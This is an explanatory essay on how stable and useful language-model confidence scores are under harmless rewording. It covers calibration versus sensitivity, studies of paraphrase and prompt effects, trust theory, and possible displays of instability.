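Most confidence scores moved only a little, both under harmless rewording and when the answer's meaning changed. If a chatbot gives two contradictory answers with nearly the same verbalized confidence, the scores give the user almost no help in choosing between them.

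The stability figures make the confidence scores look more stable than they are. Stability is 1 minus the standard deviation, which can't exceed 0.5 for numbers between 0 and 1, so the lowest possible stability is 0.5, not 0. A score that was 90% under half the instructions and 77% under the other half, like the one in the income example, would have a stability of 0.935.

An average can also hide a few extreme cases. If 98% of questions had perfectly steady scores and the other 2% had scores that jumped between 0% and 100%, stability could still be 0.99. Xia and colleagues found such a jump when they asked a large Mistral model which element has the symbol Ti. Its answer meant the same under all ten instructions, but its verbalized confidence was 100% under five and 0% under the other five.

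### What low sensitivity means

Two different answers can deserve the same score, because both may be wrong. Xia and colleagues therefore also compared pairs in which only one answer was right with pairs in which both were right or both were wrong. For the "True" probability, sensitivity was 0.35 in the first group and 0.23 in the second, so this score did respond to correctness. For verbalized confidence, sensitivity was 0.089 and 0.084, almost the same whether or not the answers differed in correctness.

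High sensitivity isn't enough either, because the formula uses only the size of the difference and ignores its direction. In one example, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model answered a question about which lens is thicker at the edges than in the middle. Its verbalized confidence was 100% for the wrong answer, "Convex", and 0% for the correct answers, "Concave" and "Concave lens". The score has perfect answer stability and perfect sensitivity for this question, even though the confidences are reversed.

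Methods that reacted more to a change of meaning also tended to react more to a change of wording. Across models and methods, sensitivity and answer stability had a rank correlation of −0.80. For example, the classifier that reads the internal state after the answer had the highest sensitivity on SciQ, but in the lens example it gave "Concave" 100% and "Concave lens" 7%. Xia and colleagues suggest this happens because the classifier uses only the state at the last token, which differs between the two phrases.

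However, developers may not have to give up sensitivity to evidence to get a score that stays stable under rewording. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) tested a calibrated estimate on two models, with 12 scenarios for each. The estimates counted as equivalent after a paraphrase in 94% of comparisons for one model and 100% for the other, yet they changed strongly when the text included contradicting evidence. When the same information came in a different order, the rates were only 71% and 81%. Twelve scenarios per model is also a small sample.

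Verbalized confidence may be insensitive because it reflects a model's commitment to its answer more than the chance that the answer is right. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had four models answer a question, state their confidence and later decide whether to give the answer to a user or abstain. Stated confidence predicted this decision much better than it predicted whether the answer was right. Calibrated token probabilities were more closely tied to correctness. If a model is equally ready to commit to "Canberra" and "Sydney" once it has written either, its stated confidence will be similar for both.

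### How a score that ignores the answer can look good

The simulation by Xia and colleagues, in which a score based only on the difficulty of the question did well on calibration and ranking, shows why the usual tests miss this problem. They gave each simulated question a chance s of getting a right answer, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and compared four kinds of score:

| Score | Calibration error (ECE) | Ranking (AUROC) | Answer stability | Sensitivity |
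|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% if the answer is right, 0% if wrong | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The question's chance s | 0.01 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 50% for everything | 0.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 100% with probability s, otherwise 0% | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.18 |

The second score is calibrated by construction, since answers to questions with s = 0.9 are right 90% of the time. Its good ranking comes from the mix of questions. Right answers come mostly from easy questions and wrong ones mostly from hard questions, so the scores of right answers have density 2s and those of wrong answers have density 2(1 − s). The chance that a right answer outscores a wrong one is

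$$\int_0^1 2s\,(2s-s^2)\,ds = \frac{4}{3}-\frac{1}{2} = \frac{5}{6} \approx 0.83$$

Almost all of these comparisons are between answers to different questions, so ties between answers to the same question hardly affect AUROC.

One of the real methods works similarly. The classifier that uses the model's internal state from before the answer produces a score that can't depend on what that answer is, so its sensitivity is zero. Yet on PopQA, the set on which the models were least accurate, it had a calibration error of only 0.08 and an AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.61 and 0.66 for verbalized confidence. A developer who looked only at these figures would sensibly choose the classifier. Its score could help a user decide which questions to take elsewhere, but it couldn't help them choose between two answers to the same question.

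The last row of the table shows that noise can raise measured sensitivity. A partly random score gets 0.18, because the measure counts chance differences in either direction as sensitivity. Token probabilities got about the same on SciQ. They were much more stable than the partly random score, at 0.92 compared with 0.72, so noise probably doesn't account for all of their sensitivity, but it may account for some.

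### When the question is reworded

Xia and colleagues reworded only the instructions around the questions, not the questions themselves. Their tasks were factual questions with short answers in English, so the results may not apply to long replies, advice or reasoning. They also left out scores based on agreement among repeated answers, because their own measures need repeated answers to compare. One advantage of agreement scores is that the shares of replies supporting different answers can't add up to more than 100%, so "Canberra" and "Sydney" can't both get 90%.

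Their prompt stability also covers only cases where the answer kept its meaning. On PopQA, 64% of the instructions produced an answer equivalent to the first one, compared with 88% on TriviaQA. The excluded cases, where the model's answer depends on the wording, are probably the ones where a user most needs a reliable score.

Researchers can measure how often a model's answers change by paraphrasing the questions. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models several versions of each question from two factual and two mathematical sets. They discarded paraphrases that were too close to the original wording or failed automatic checks of meaning. Human reviewers checked about 1,250 pairs of questions and agreed that the two had the same meaning in 92% to 98% of cases. The team also turned off randomness in the models' replies.

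Accuracy usually changed by no more than 5 percentage points. But for some combinations of model and question set, the result for the original wording differed from the most common result across the paraphrases on more than a fifth of questions. These changes largely cancel out in the average. On one set of factual questions, GPT-3.5's result changed on 16% of questions, but its accuracy differed by only 0.5 points. Not all of these changes were between right and wrong, since declining to answer counted as a separate result. The newest commercial model tested was GPT-4.1, so current models may do better.

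Language models can give different answers even to identical prompts, so some of the differences between answers to paraphrased prompts could be due to chance. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) tested this by comparing repeated answers to one wording with answers to different wordings, at the same level of randomness. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and question set, it was more common for one answer to be right and the other wrong when the wording changed. On one question set, this happened with a small Qwen model in 6.6% of comparisons when the wording stayed the same and in 17.2% when it changed.

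Specialised systems have the same problem. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) paraphrased questions to four systems that answer questions about images of tissue samples. Between 8% and 23% of answers changed, with no detectable change in accuracy.

None of these three studies measured whether confidence scores moved along with the answers, but they show why a check on overall calibration could miss the instability. If a model gets a question right in six of ten equally common phrasings, a score of 60% matches its accuracy across those phrasings. But a user who chooses one of the other four gets a wrong answer, and can't tell from the score that a different phrasing would have worked.

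### Rewording the request for a score

Verbalized confidence depends on two prompts, a request for an answer and a request for the model's confidence in it. In a further test, Xia and colleagues found that rewording the second prompt shifts the confidence scores more. Prompt stability averaged 0.986 when they reworded the request for an answer and 0.913 when they reworded the request for confidence. The typical spread of scores for one answer was therefore about 1.4 percentage points in the first case and 8.7 in the second.

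The seven requests used scales from 0 to 1, 0 to 10 and 0% to 100%, words such as "probability" and "certainty", and a list of phrases from "Almost No Chance" to "Almost certain". Some of the spread in scores comes from turning phrases into numbers. "Almost certain" counted as 95%, so a model choosing from the list could not express 100% confidence. Larger models' scores varied less than those of smaller models.

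Meyer and colleagues ran a similar test on newer models, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash. They kept 99 answers fixed for each model and asked for confidence again, once with a paraphrase and once by asking for the chance that the answer was wrong. Scores moved by 4 to 8 percentage points on average. Between 4% and 9% of answers, only four to nine of the 99, crossed an 80% threshold. An app that showed only answers above 80% would have hidden or revealed them because of the phrasing of a prompt that users never see. Some of the changes in Sonnet's scores may be random, because the researchers couldn't control the randomness in its replies.

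Changing the scale alone can change which numbers a model uses. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) found that scores from GPT-5.2 and Llama 4 Maverick clustered heavily on round numbers when the request specified a scale from 0 to 100, and that other scales changed this pattern. A drop from 90% to 85% may therefore be a step from one commonly used number to the next.

Token probabilities can be computed without asking the model how confident it is, but they can depend on the prompt even more than stated confidence does. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) took short answers from five small open models and computed each answer's token score after different prompts. The average score was 15% when the prompt contained only the question and 73% with the prompt that had originally produced the answer. The order of the scores also changed, and AUROC rose from 0.57 to 0.76.

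This is probably because a chatbot given only a question tends to answer in a full sentence, so a bare "Canberra" is an improbable reply however confident the model is. Adding an instruction to give only a short guess produced most of the improvement in ranking, which fits this explanation. It would also explain why token scores were so much steadier for Xia and colleagues, whose ten instructions all asked for short answers. Developers who choose a threshold under one prompt need to check it again if they change the prompt.

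A better-worded request for a confidence score might change the score without removing what inflates it. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) looked for the internal parts of a small Qwen model that inflate its stated confidence. For each of three alternative requests, six to eight of the ten most influential parts were the same as for the original request.

### Rewording the answer

A correct answer can get a lower confidence score because of how it is worded. Kim and Kang gave models two accepted names for the same answer and asked how likely each was to be right. The models' stated confidence was 11 percentage points higher on average for the question set's main name than for the first alternative listed. The main name also matched the wording of the models' own correct answers 77% of the time, compared with 18% for the alternative.

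This seems to conflict with the answer stability of 1.00 that Xia and colleagues found for verbalized confidence. But the model being tested wrote all the equivalent answers they used, so the answers were probably worded in similar and familiar ways. A score might be steady for a model's own answers and much less steady for answers from a user, a document or another model. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found lower scores for answers in a user's message, which is another reason to test these cases separately.

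Kim and Kang also compared right answers with plausible wrong ones that another model had given to the same question. The right answer scored only 6 points higher on average. It scored higher in about a third of pairs, the same in 46% and lower in 22%. Stated confidence fell to 18% for answers taken from unrelated questions, so the models took some account of the answer. But they were poor at rejecting believable wrong answers, which users are likely to miss too. These five models are small, and larger ones may separate right answers from wrong ones better.

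Repeating a question in conversation also adds no evidence. In *Not One Belief* (2026), the "True" probability changed mainly when someone contradicted the answer, and barely moved when someone asked again or agreed. Stated confidence changed mostly in one model, as the conversation got longer rather than in response to evidence.

### Typos and deliberate attacks

Brom (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, tested how typing errors affect models that choose among options supplied by a program, such as which department should handle a customer's message. Software can accept such a model's decision when its confidence is above a threshold and send other cases to a person. Brom set thresholds on clean text so that accepted decisions would reach a promised accuracy, but ordinary typing errors pushed accuracy below that level. Even when the model's confidence was 99.99%, a single typo chosen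 to change its decision could still do so.

Ideally, confidence would fall along with accuracy on messy text, so that more cases went to a person and the accepted ones stayed accurate. The accepted cases were less accurate than promised, so confidence must not have fallen enough. Training on text with typos raised accuracy on noisy messages without lowering it on clean ones, though Brom describes those runs as exploratory. Chatbots may cope better with misspellings than these models do.

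Deliberately chosen wording can do more damage. Obadinma and Zhu (2025) showed in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* that adversarial wording can lower a model's verbalized confidence and change its answers.

### Using rewordings as a confidence score

If answers to hard questions change more often under rewording, a developer can use such changes as a warning that a question is hard. Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, gave a model each problem in seven equivalent forms, including a rephrasing, a dialogue and a Chinese translation. They counted how many of the 21 pairs of answers agreed.

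On one multiple-choice algebra problem, a small Qwen model chose the right option, E, when given the original wording. Across seven rewritten versions, it chose E twice and A three times, and twice gave no usable answer. Of the 21 possible pairs of rewritten versions, one agreed on E and three agreed on A, so agreement was 19%. The problem was hard, and three-quarters of a reference group of models got it wrong. A user who saw only the answer to the original wording would have had no sign of this difficulty. But the low agreement doesn't show which answer is right, and a majority vote would have picked A, the wrong one.

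Over two sets of 500 mathematics problems, disagreement between a model's answers to reworded versions of a problem correlated at 0.53 to 0.56 with the share of other models that failed the problem. The relationship held even among problems that the tested model had answered correctly, so disagreement can indicate that a problem is hard even when the model gets it right. However, the method requires seven extra answers per question, and the length of a single solution predicted difficulty about as well.

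## When trust in a confidence score is warranted

People can trust a confidence score for a bad reason and still make good decisions with it. Suppose a user trusts the income system because its screen looks professional. If the system happens to be accurate, that trust leads to good decisions. But the user would have trusted an inaccurate system with the same screen just as much.

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) uses a similar example to separate warranted from unwarranted trust. Trust is warranted if the system's trustworthiness causes it. One way to test this is to make the system worse, leave everything else alone and see whether people trust it less. A generous budget may pay for both a polished interface and an accurate model, so the two often go together, but trust that comes from the interface would survive a fall in accuracy.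 *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) makes the same distinction and says that trust can be appropriate without being warranted.

Jacovi and colleagues argue that trust in a system is always trust that it will do something in particular, which they call a contract. For a confidence score, the contract might be that answers scored 90% are right 90% of the time. A more demanding contract is that the score reflects how likely each individual answer is to be right.

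Dorsch and Moll think raising people's trust in decision support systems is worthwhile, because people sometimes reject advice they should consider. More trust could improve decisions when the advice is good. But if showing a confidence score would raise trust in a bad system just as much, the extra trust is unwarranted, even when it does no harm.

### An argument for trusting the score

The case for trusting a confidence score can be set out in four premises:

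1. Users rely on an answer more when its score is high.
2. High scores go with right answers on the cases where people use the system.
3. The score does not move for irrelevant reasons.
4. Users would rely on the scores less if premise 2 or 3 were false.
5. So users' trust in the scores is warranted.

Premises 2 and 3 describe a trustworthy score. Premise 4 makes the trust depend on that trustworthiness. Without Premise 4, the argument would show only that the trust turns out well.

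Confidence scores had some influence of their own in the income experiment by Zhang and colleagues, so Premise 1 doesn't hold only because high-scoring answers are easier to agree with. People agreed with the model more often when its confidence was high, even if they couldn't see its scores, but this difference was larger among people who could see them (F(4,256) = 3.82, p = .005). In other experiments the scores had very little influence, and where people ignore a score, there is no reliance on it to justify.

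Evidence for premise 2 always comes from past cases, but users need the premise to hold for new ones. Jacovi and colleagues call trust based on a system's record "extrinsic" and describe it as trust in the evaluation. For this trust to be warranted, the test cases must resemble the ones people now bring to the system, their labels must be correct, and the measure must match the contract. Users usually can't check any of this. A developer can answer much of the objection by comparing scores with outcomes from actual use and claiming accuracy only for the kinds of cases that comparison covers.

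Taken literally, premise 3 is false of most systems, since faint noise can change a classifier's score and rewording can change a language model's. But users don't need a perfectly steady score, so the premise is more reasonable if it means that harmless changes rarely move a score far enough to change what the user does. For someone who accepts answers scoring above 75%, a move between 92% and 95% makes no difference, but a drop from 77% to 74% changes the decision.

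Jacovi and colleagues also describe "intrinsic" trust, which people gain when they understand how a system reaches its decisions and find that this process matches their idea of good reasoning. In one of their examples, people expect a model not to base a decision on the number of commas in a text. A confidence score that depends on the number of commas violates the same expectation, even if the answer doesn't change.

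Premise 4 is the weakest because users who get no feedback are unlikely to notice unreliable scores. A user who enters each case once, in one wording, cannot notice that another wording would have produced a different score.

Users who come to trust a model less may still rely on it as much. In *PaperTrail* (2026), 26 people used an interface that showed how far research papers supported the claims in a language model's answers. They reported less trust in the model than with an ordinary interface (p = .015), but their reliance on the model didn't change significantly, possibly because several of them ran short of time to edit the answers.

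Users' trust in a confidence score can be warranted even if they can't detect bad scores themselves. If a hospital checks its system's scores every month and switches them off when they fail the check, doctors' reliance depends on the quality of the scores even though no doctor measures it. Jacovi and colleagues similarly count expert opinion as a way for non-experts to gain warranted trust. But a hospital that only compares scores with outcomes would detect poor calibration and could miss instability under small input changes.

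### A calibrated score that depends on wording

Suppose a system answers 300 easy questions, with a 90% chance of being right on each, and 300 hard ones, with a 60% chance on each. A question's wording doesn't affect the system's answer, but one time in three the wording causes the system to misclassify the question as easy or hard when it computes the confidence score.

The questions that the system treats as easy are then two-thirds easy and one-third hard, and the questions that it treats as hard are the reverse. The shares of right answers in these two groups are

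$$\tfrac{2}{3}\times 90\% + \tfrac{1}{3}\times 60\% = 80\% \qquad\text{and}\qquad \tfrac{1}{3}\times 90\% + \tfrac{2}{3}\times 60\% = 70\%$$

If the system displays 80% and 70%, its scores are perfectly calibrated, but no single question has an 80% or 70% chance of a right answer, and any question can get either score depending on how it is worded. A user who accepts answers scoring above 75% and checks the rest will therefore accept or check a given answer only because of the question's wording.

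The table compares these scores with steady ones that always identify the type of question, and with accepting half the answers at random:

| Scores | Answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers checked unnecessarily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady, 90% or 60% | 300 | 30 | 180 |
| Dependent on wording, 80% or 70% | 300 | 60 | 210 |
| None, half accepted at random | 300 | 75 | 225 |

When scores depend on wording, the user accepts twice as many wrong answers, 60 instead of 30. Suppose that accepting a right answer earns 1 point, accepting a wrong one loses 3, and checking earns nothing. A cutoff of 75% then makes sense, because accepting an answer with exactly that chance of being right earns nothing on average. The user earns 270 − 90 = 180 points with the steady scores and 240 − 180 = 60 with the unstable ones, so instability removes two-thirds of the benefit even though the calibration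 error is zero in both cases.

If a user sees only "80%" and doesn't know how the question's wording affected it, 80% is the right estimate of the chance that the answer is correct, and accepting the answer is the best decision available. The scores also correctly predict how many accepted answers will be wrong. They are much less useful for comparing two questions, because the question with the lower score may be the easier one.

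When premise 2 holds on average, the need for premise 3 therefore depends on the contract. A manager who uses the scores only to predict the total number of errors doesn't need premise 3. Someone deciding whether to accept one answer probably expects the score to reflect that question, and an accurate average isn't enough for that.

Instability can also make the average wrong. Suppose the user rewords every question that gets 70% until it gets 80%. If each new wording gives the system another chance to misjudge the question, every answer will eventually have a score of 80%, but only 75% of the answers will be right. Premise 2 holds in this example only if nobody chooses a wording for its effect on the score.

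### Scores and the user's own confidence

Users often have their own idea of how likely an answer is to be right, and a calibrated score may not combine well with it. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2023) shows that a rational user with calibrated scores may still be unable to make the best decisions. The problem disappears if the scores are aligned with the user's own confidence, so that an outcome never becomes less likely as the two rise. Let r(a, h) be the share of cases where the outcome is "yes" when the AI's confidence in "yes" is a and the user's is h. The largest violation of this rule is then

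$$\max_{a\le a',\;h\le h'} \bigl[\,r(a,h) - r(a',h')\,\bigr]$$

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, tested the idea in a card game with 703 people. In each of 24 rounds, participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65, guessed whether a card drawn at random from the pile was red or black, and gave their confidence that it was red. Then they saw the AI's confidence and could revise their answers. They gained a point for a right guess and lost one for a wrong guess, and earned 12 pence for each point they had at the end.

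The AI was perfectly calibrated because each of its scores covered two piles, one with more red cards than the score implied and one with fewer by the same number. As in the example with 80% and 70%, each score was right on average but didn't match either pile. But the scores were completely stable, since the same pile always got the same score.

The researchers controlled alignment by choosing which cards people saw. Some participants saw a fair sample of the pile. Others saw extra red cards when the pile was redder than the AI's score implied and extra black cards when it was less red, which exaggerated the difference. For a third group, the extra cards were the opposite color, which gave them a misleading impression of how the pile differed from the score.

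The researchers also tried to correct the scores for people who saw misleading cards. Using data from 302 of the participants, they applied multicalibration, which aims to calibrate scores separately at each level of the user's own confidence.

| Cards shown | AI scores | Largest alignment error |
|---|---|---|
| Fair sample | Original | 0.06 |
| Difference exaggerated | Original | 0.10 |
| Misleading | Original | 0.20 |
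| Misleading | Repaired | 0.12 |

The best guess in each round was the majority colour of the whole pile. When participants first guessed the other colour, those who saw fair or exaggerated samples corrected their guess at least 15 percentage points more often than those who saw misleading ones. Repairing the scores improved final guesses by only about 2 points. The evidence for that improvement was strong when the first guess was already the best one and weak otherwise.

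The 15-point difference can't be attributed to alignment alone, because the groups also saw different cards. The AI disagreed with participants' first guesses more often in the better-aligned groups, which gave it more chances to correct them. The comparison using repaired scores is a cleaner test, because both groups saw the same kind of misleading cards. It suggests that alignment helps, but perhaps not by much. The repair reduced the error only to 0.12, and Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez expect a more thorough repair to have a larger effect.

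*Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026) proves that perfect alignment makes it possible to learn the best decision rule more efficiently. Premise 2 may therefore need to be stronger for users with relevant knowledge. High scores should go with right answers both among the cases the user feels sure about and among those the user doubts.

### How people react to visible instability

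There seems to be no published experiment in which people see a confidence score change between two nearly identical inputs while deciding whether to accept the answer. In the closest study, *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) warned some participants about instability in advance.

The 418 UK participants each assessed an AI system's predictions for 15 skin images. Every image came with a score for melanoma (a skin cancer), a score for how familiar this kind of image was to the system, and a map of the areas that influenced the prediction. Before starting, one group learned, with examples, that rotating, blurring or brightening an image could greatly change the scores even though the skin lesion was the same. A "full disclosure" group saw one confident and one unconfident prediction but no distorted images, and a "low information" group saw no example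 predictions.

| Introduction | Average trust in the predictions (0 to 1) |
|---|---|
| Low information | 0.67 |
| Full disclosure | 0.71 |
| Full disclosure and warning about instability | 0.73 |

People who were warned about the instability trusted the predictions slightly more than the low-information group, but they had also received everything in the full disclosure, which could explain the difference. Comparing them with the full-disclosure group isolates the warning better. That difference was not statistically significant (p = .42), so the warning apparently had little effect on trust.

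That may be because participants never saw an unstable score on the cases they were judging. They also didn't learn which predictions were right, and their trust did not come to match the system's accuracy more closely over the 15 cases. They risked nothing by trusting a wrong prediction, and Jacovi and colleagues argue that real trust requires risk. The experiment also doesn't test premise 4 directly, because that would require systems that differ in stability, and all these groups judged predictions from the same system.

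People seem to react when a system's answers conflict. In *One vs. Many*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) gave 252 people one, two or three AI-written passages about which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. Passages that disagreed lowered people's opinion of the AI's ability but improved their understanding of what they had read. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them* (2025), participants gave the same answer as a chatbot 75% of the time overall, but 62% when its responses were inconsistent. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) identifies inconsistencies in an explanation as a cue that an answer may be unreliable.

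In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust*, Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025) showed 19 people either one answer from GPT-4, an old model, or ten answers to the same question. They found no statistically significant effect on trust, though the sample was very small. In interviews, some participants treated agreement among the ten answers as a sign of reliability. This could mislead them. For a question about which of three women had an elder brother, eight of the ten answers in one display began by naming Keira, who was the oldest child in her family.

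Weather forecasts are a different comparison because people are used to seeing them change. Burgeno and Joslyn (2023), in *The Impact of Forecast Inconsistency and Probabilistic Forecasts on Users' Trust*, had 398 students decide whether schools should close for snow, each time using one forecast from two days before and another from one day before. Participants trusted the forecasts more when the two differed, especially if they also saw the probability of heavy snow. Burgeno and Joslyn suggest that the change alerted people to uncertainty and made them more cautious. In their earlier experiments, inconsistency reduced trust, but less than inaccuracy did.

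These results may not apply to unstable confidence scores. A later forecast uses newer information, so a change is often an improvement, and people seem to know this. But a confidence score can fall because someone moved a comma, which adds no information about the case.

### Displays that could help

A system could show the range of scores a case gets under harmless changes, such as "77% to 90%". Nobody appears to have tested such a display. In the wording example, a range based on ten wordings would be "70% to 80%" for about 98% of questions, assuming each wording misleads the system independently. That range would warn users that the score was unstable, but it wouldn't help them tell easy questions from hard ones.

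The system could instead report how often each score came up. With enough wordings, easy questions would get a score of 80% about two-thirds of the time, and hard ones about one-third of the time. Even with three wordings, the more common score would correctly indicate whether a question is easy or hard 74% of the time, compared with 67% for a single wording. The improvement is modest, and the system has to score every question three times.

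The closest thing to a display of instability that researchers have tested is Le and colleagues' graph of how the score changes with one feature. But their graph varied features such as occupation, which should affect the score, so a display of instability would have to make clear that it shows only harmless changes. Participants also hesitated to extrapolate beyond the graph. In the income task, some people shown graphs of numerical features said they didn't have enough information, and nine of the 14 coded reasons were that the values in the question lay outside the graph.

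A record of past accuracy has better support. Experiments have found that people respond strongly to a system's visible record, sometimes more than to its scores. A record that the developer keeps up to date could also support premise 4, because users would see it get worse if the scores did. But it may not reveal instability. In the wording example, the record would correctly show that answers scored 80% were right 80% of the time, even though rewording a question could change its score. A developer could add a second figure, such as "Rewording moves the score across 75% for 44% of questions", which is how often two random wordings would disagree in that example. How users would respond to this figure is unknown.

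Another proposal is to withhold unstable scores. If the system showed a score only when three wordings of a question all gave the same one, two-thirds of the questions in the example would have no score. The remaining scores would separate the questions better, but they would no longer be calibrated, since answers scored 80% would be right 87% of the time and answers scored 70% would be right 63% of the time. The developer would have to recalibrate them after deciding which to withhold.

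Researchers have not tested this kind of withholding on users, but Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested warnings on doubtful answers. Their 210 participants read recorded conversations in which a person told an AI system which puzzle pieces to place. They then said whether they would accept each placement. Most couldn't see the board and had to judge from the AI's messages.

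| What participants saw | Right placements accepted | Wrong placements accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79% | 78% |
| Message with a description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| Description, with warnings on about half the wrong placements | 74% | 36% |
| Description, with warnings based on the model's own uncertainty | 60% | 50% |
| Original message and a view of the board | 65% | 30% |

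Warnings that the researchers placed only on wrong answers helped a great deal, but a real system couldn't do this because it would have to know which of its answers were wrong. Warnings based on the model's own uncertainty reduced acceptance of right placements by 19 percentage points and of wrong ones by only 7, compared with the description alone. On these placements, the model's stated confidence was no better than chance at separating right from wrong.

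Withholding unstable scores could have the same drawback if users treat a missing score as a warning. This would help them find errors only if unstable scores were more common for wrong answers. In the wording example they aren't, because the scores of easy and hard questions are equally likely to change. Instability may be a better sign of error in real systems, since language models' answers to mathematics problems tend to vary more under rewording when the problem is hard. A developer would need to check whether the scores also vary more on hard problems before using their instability as a warning.
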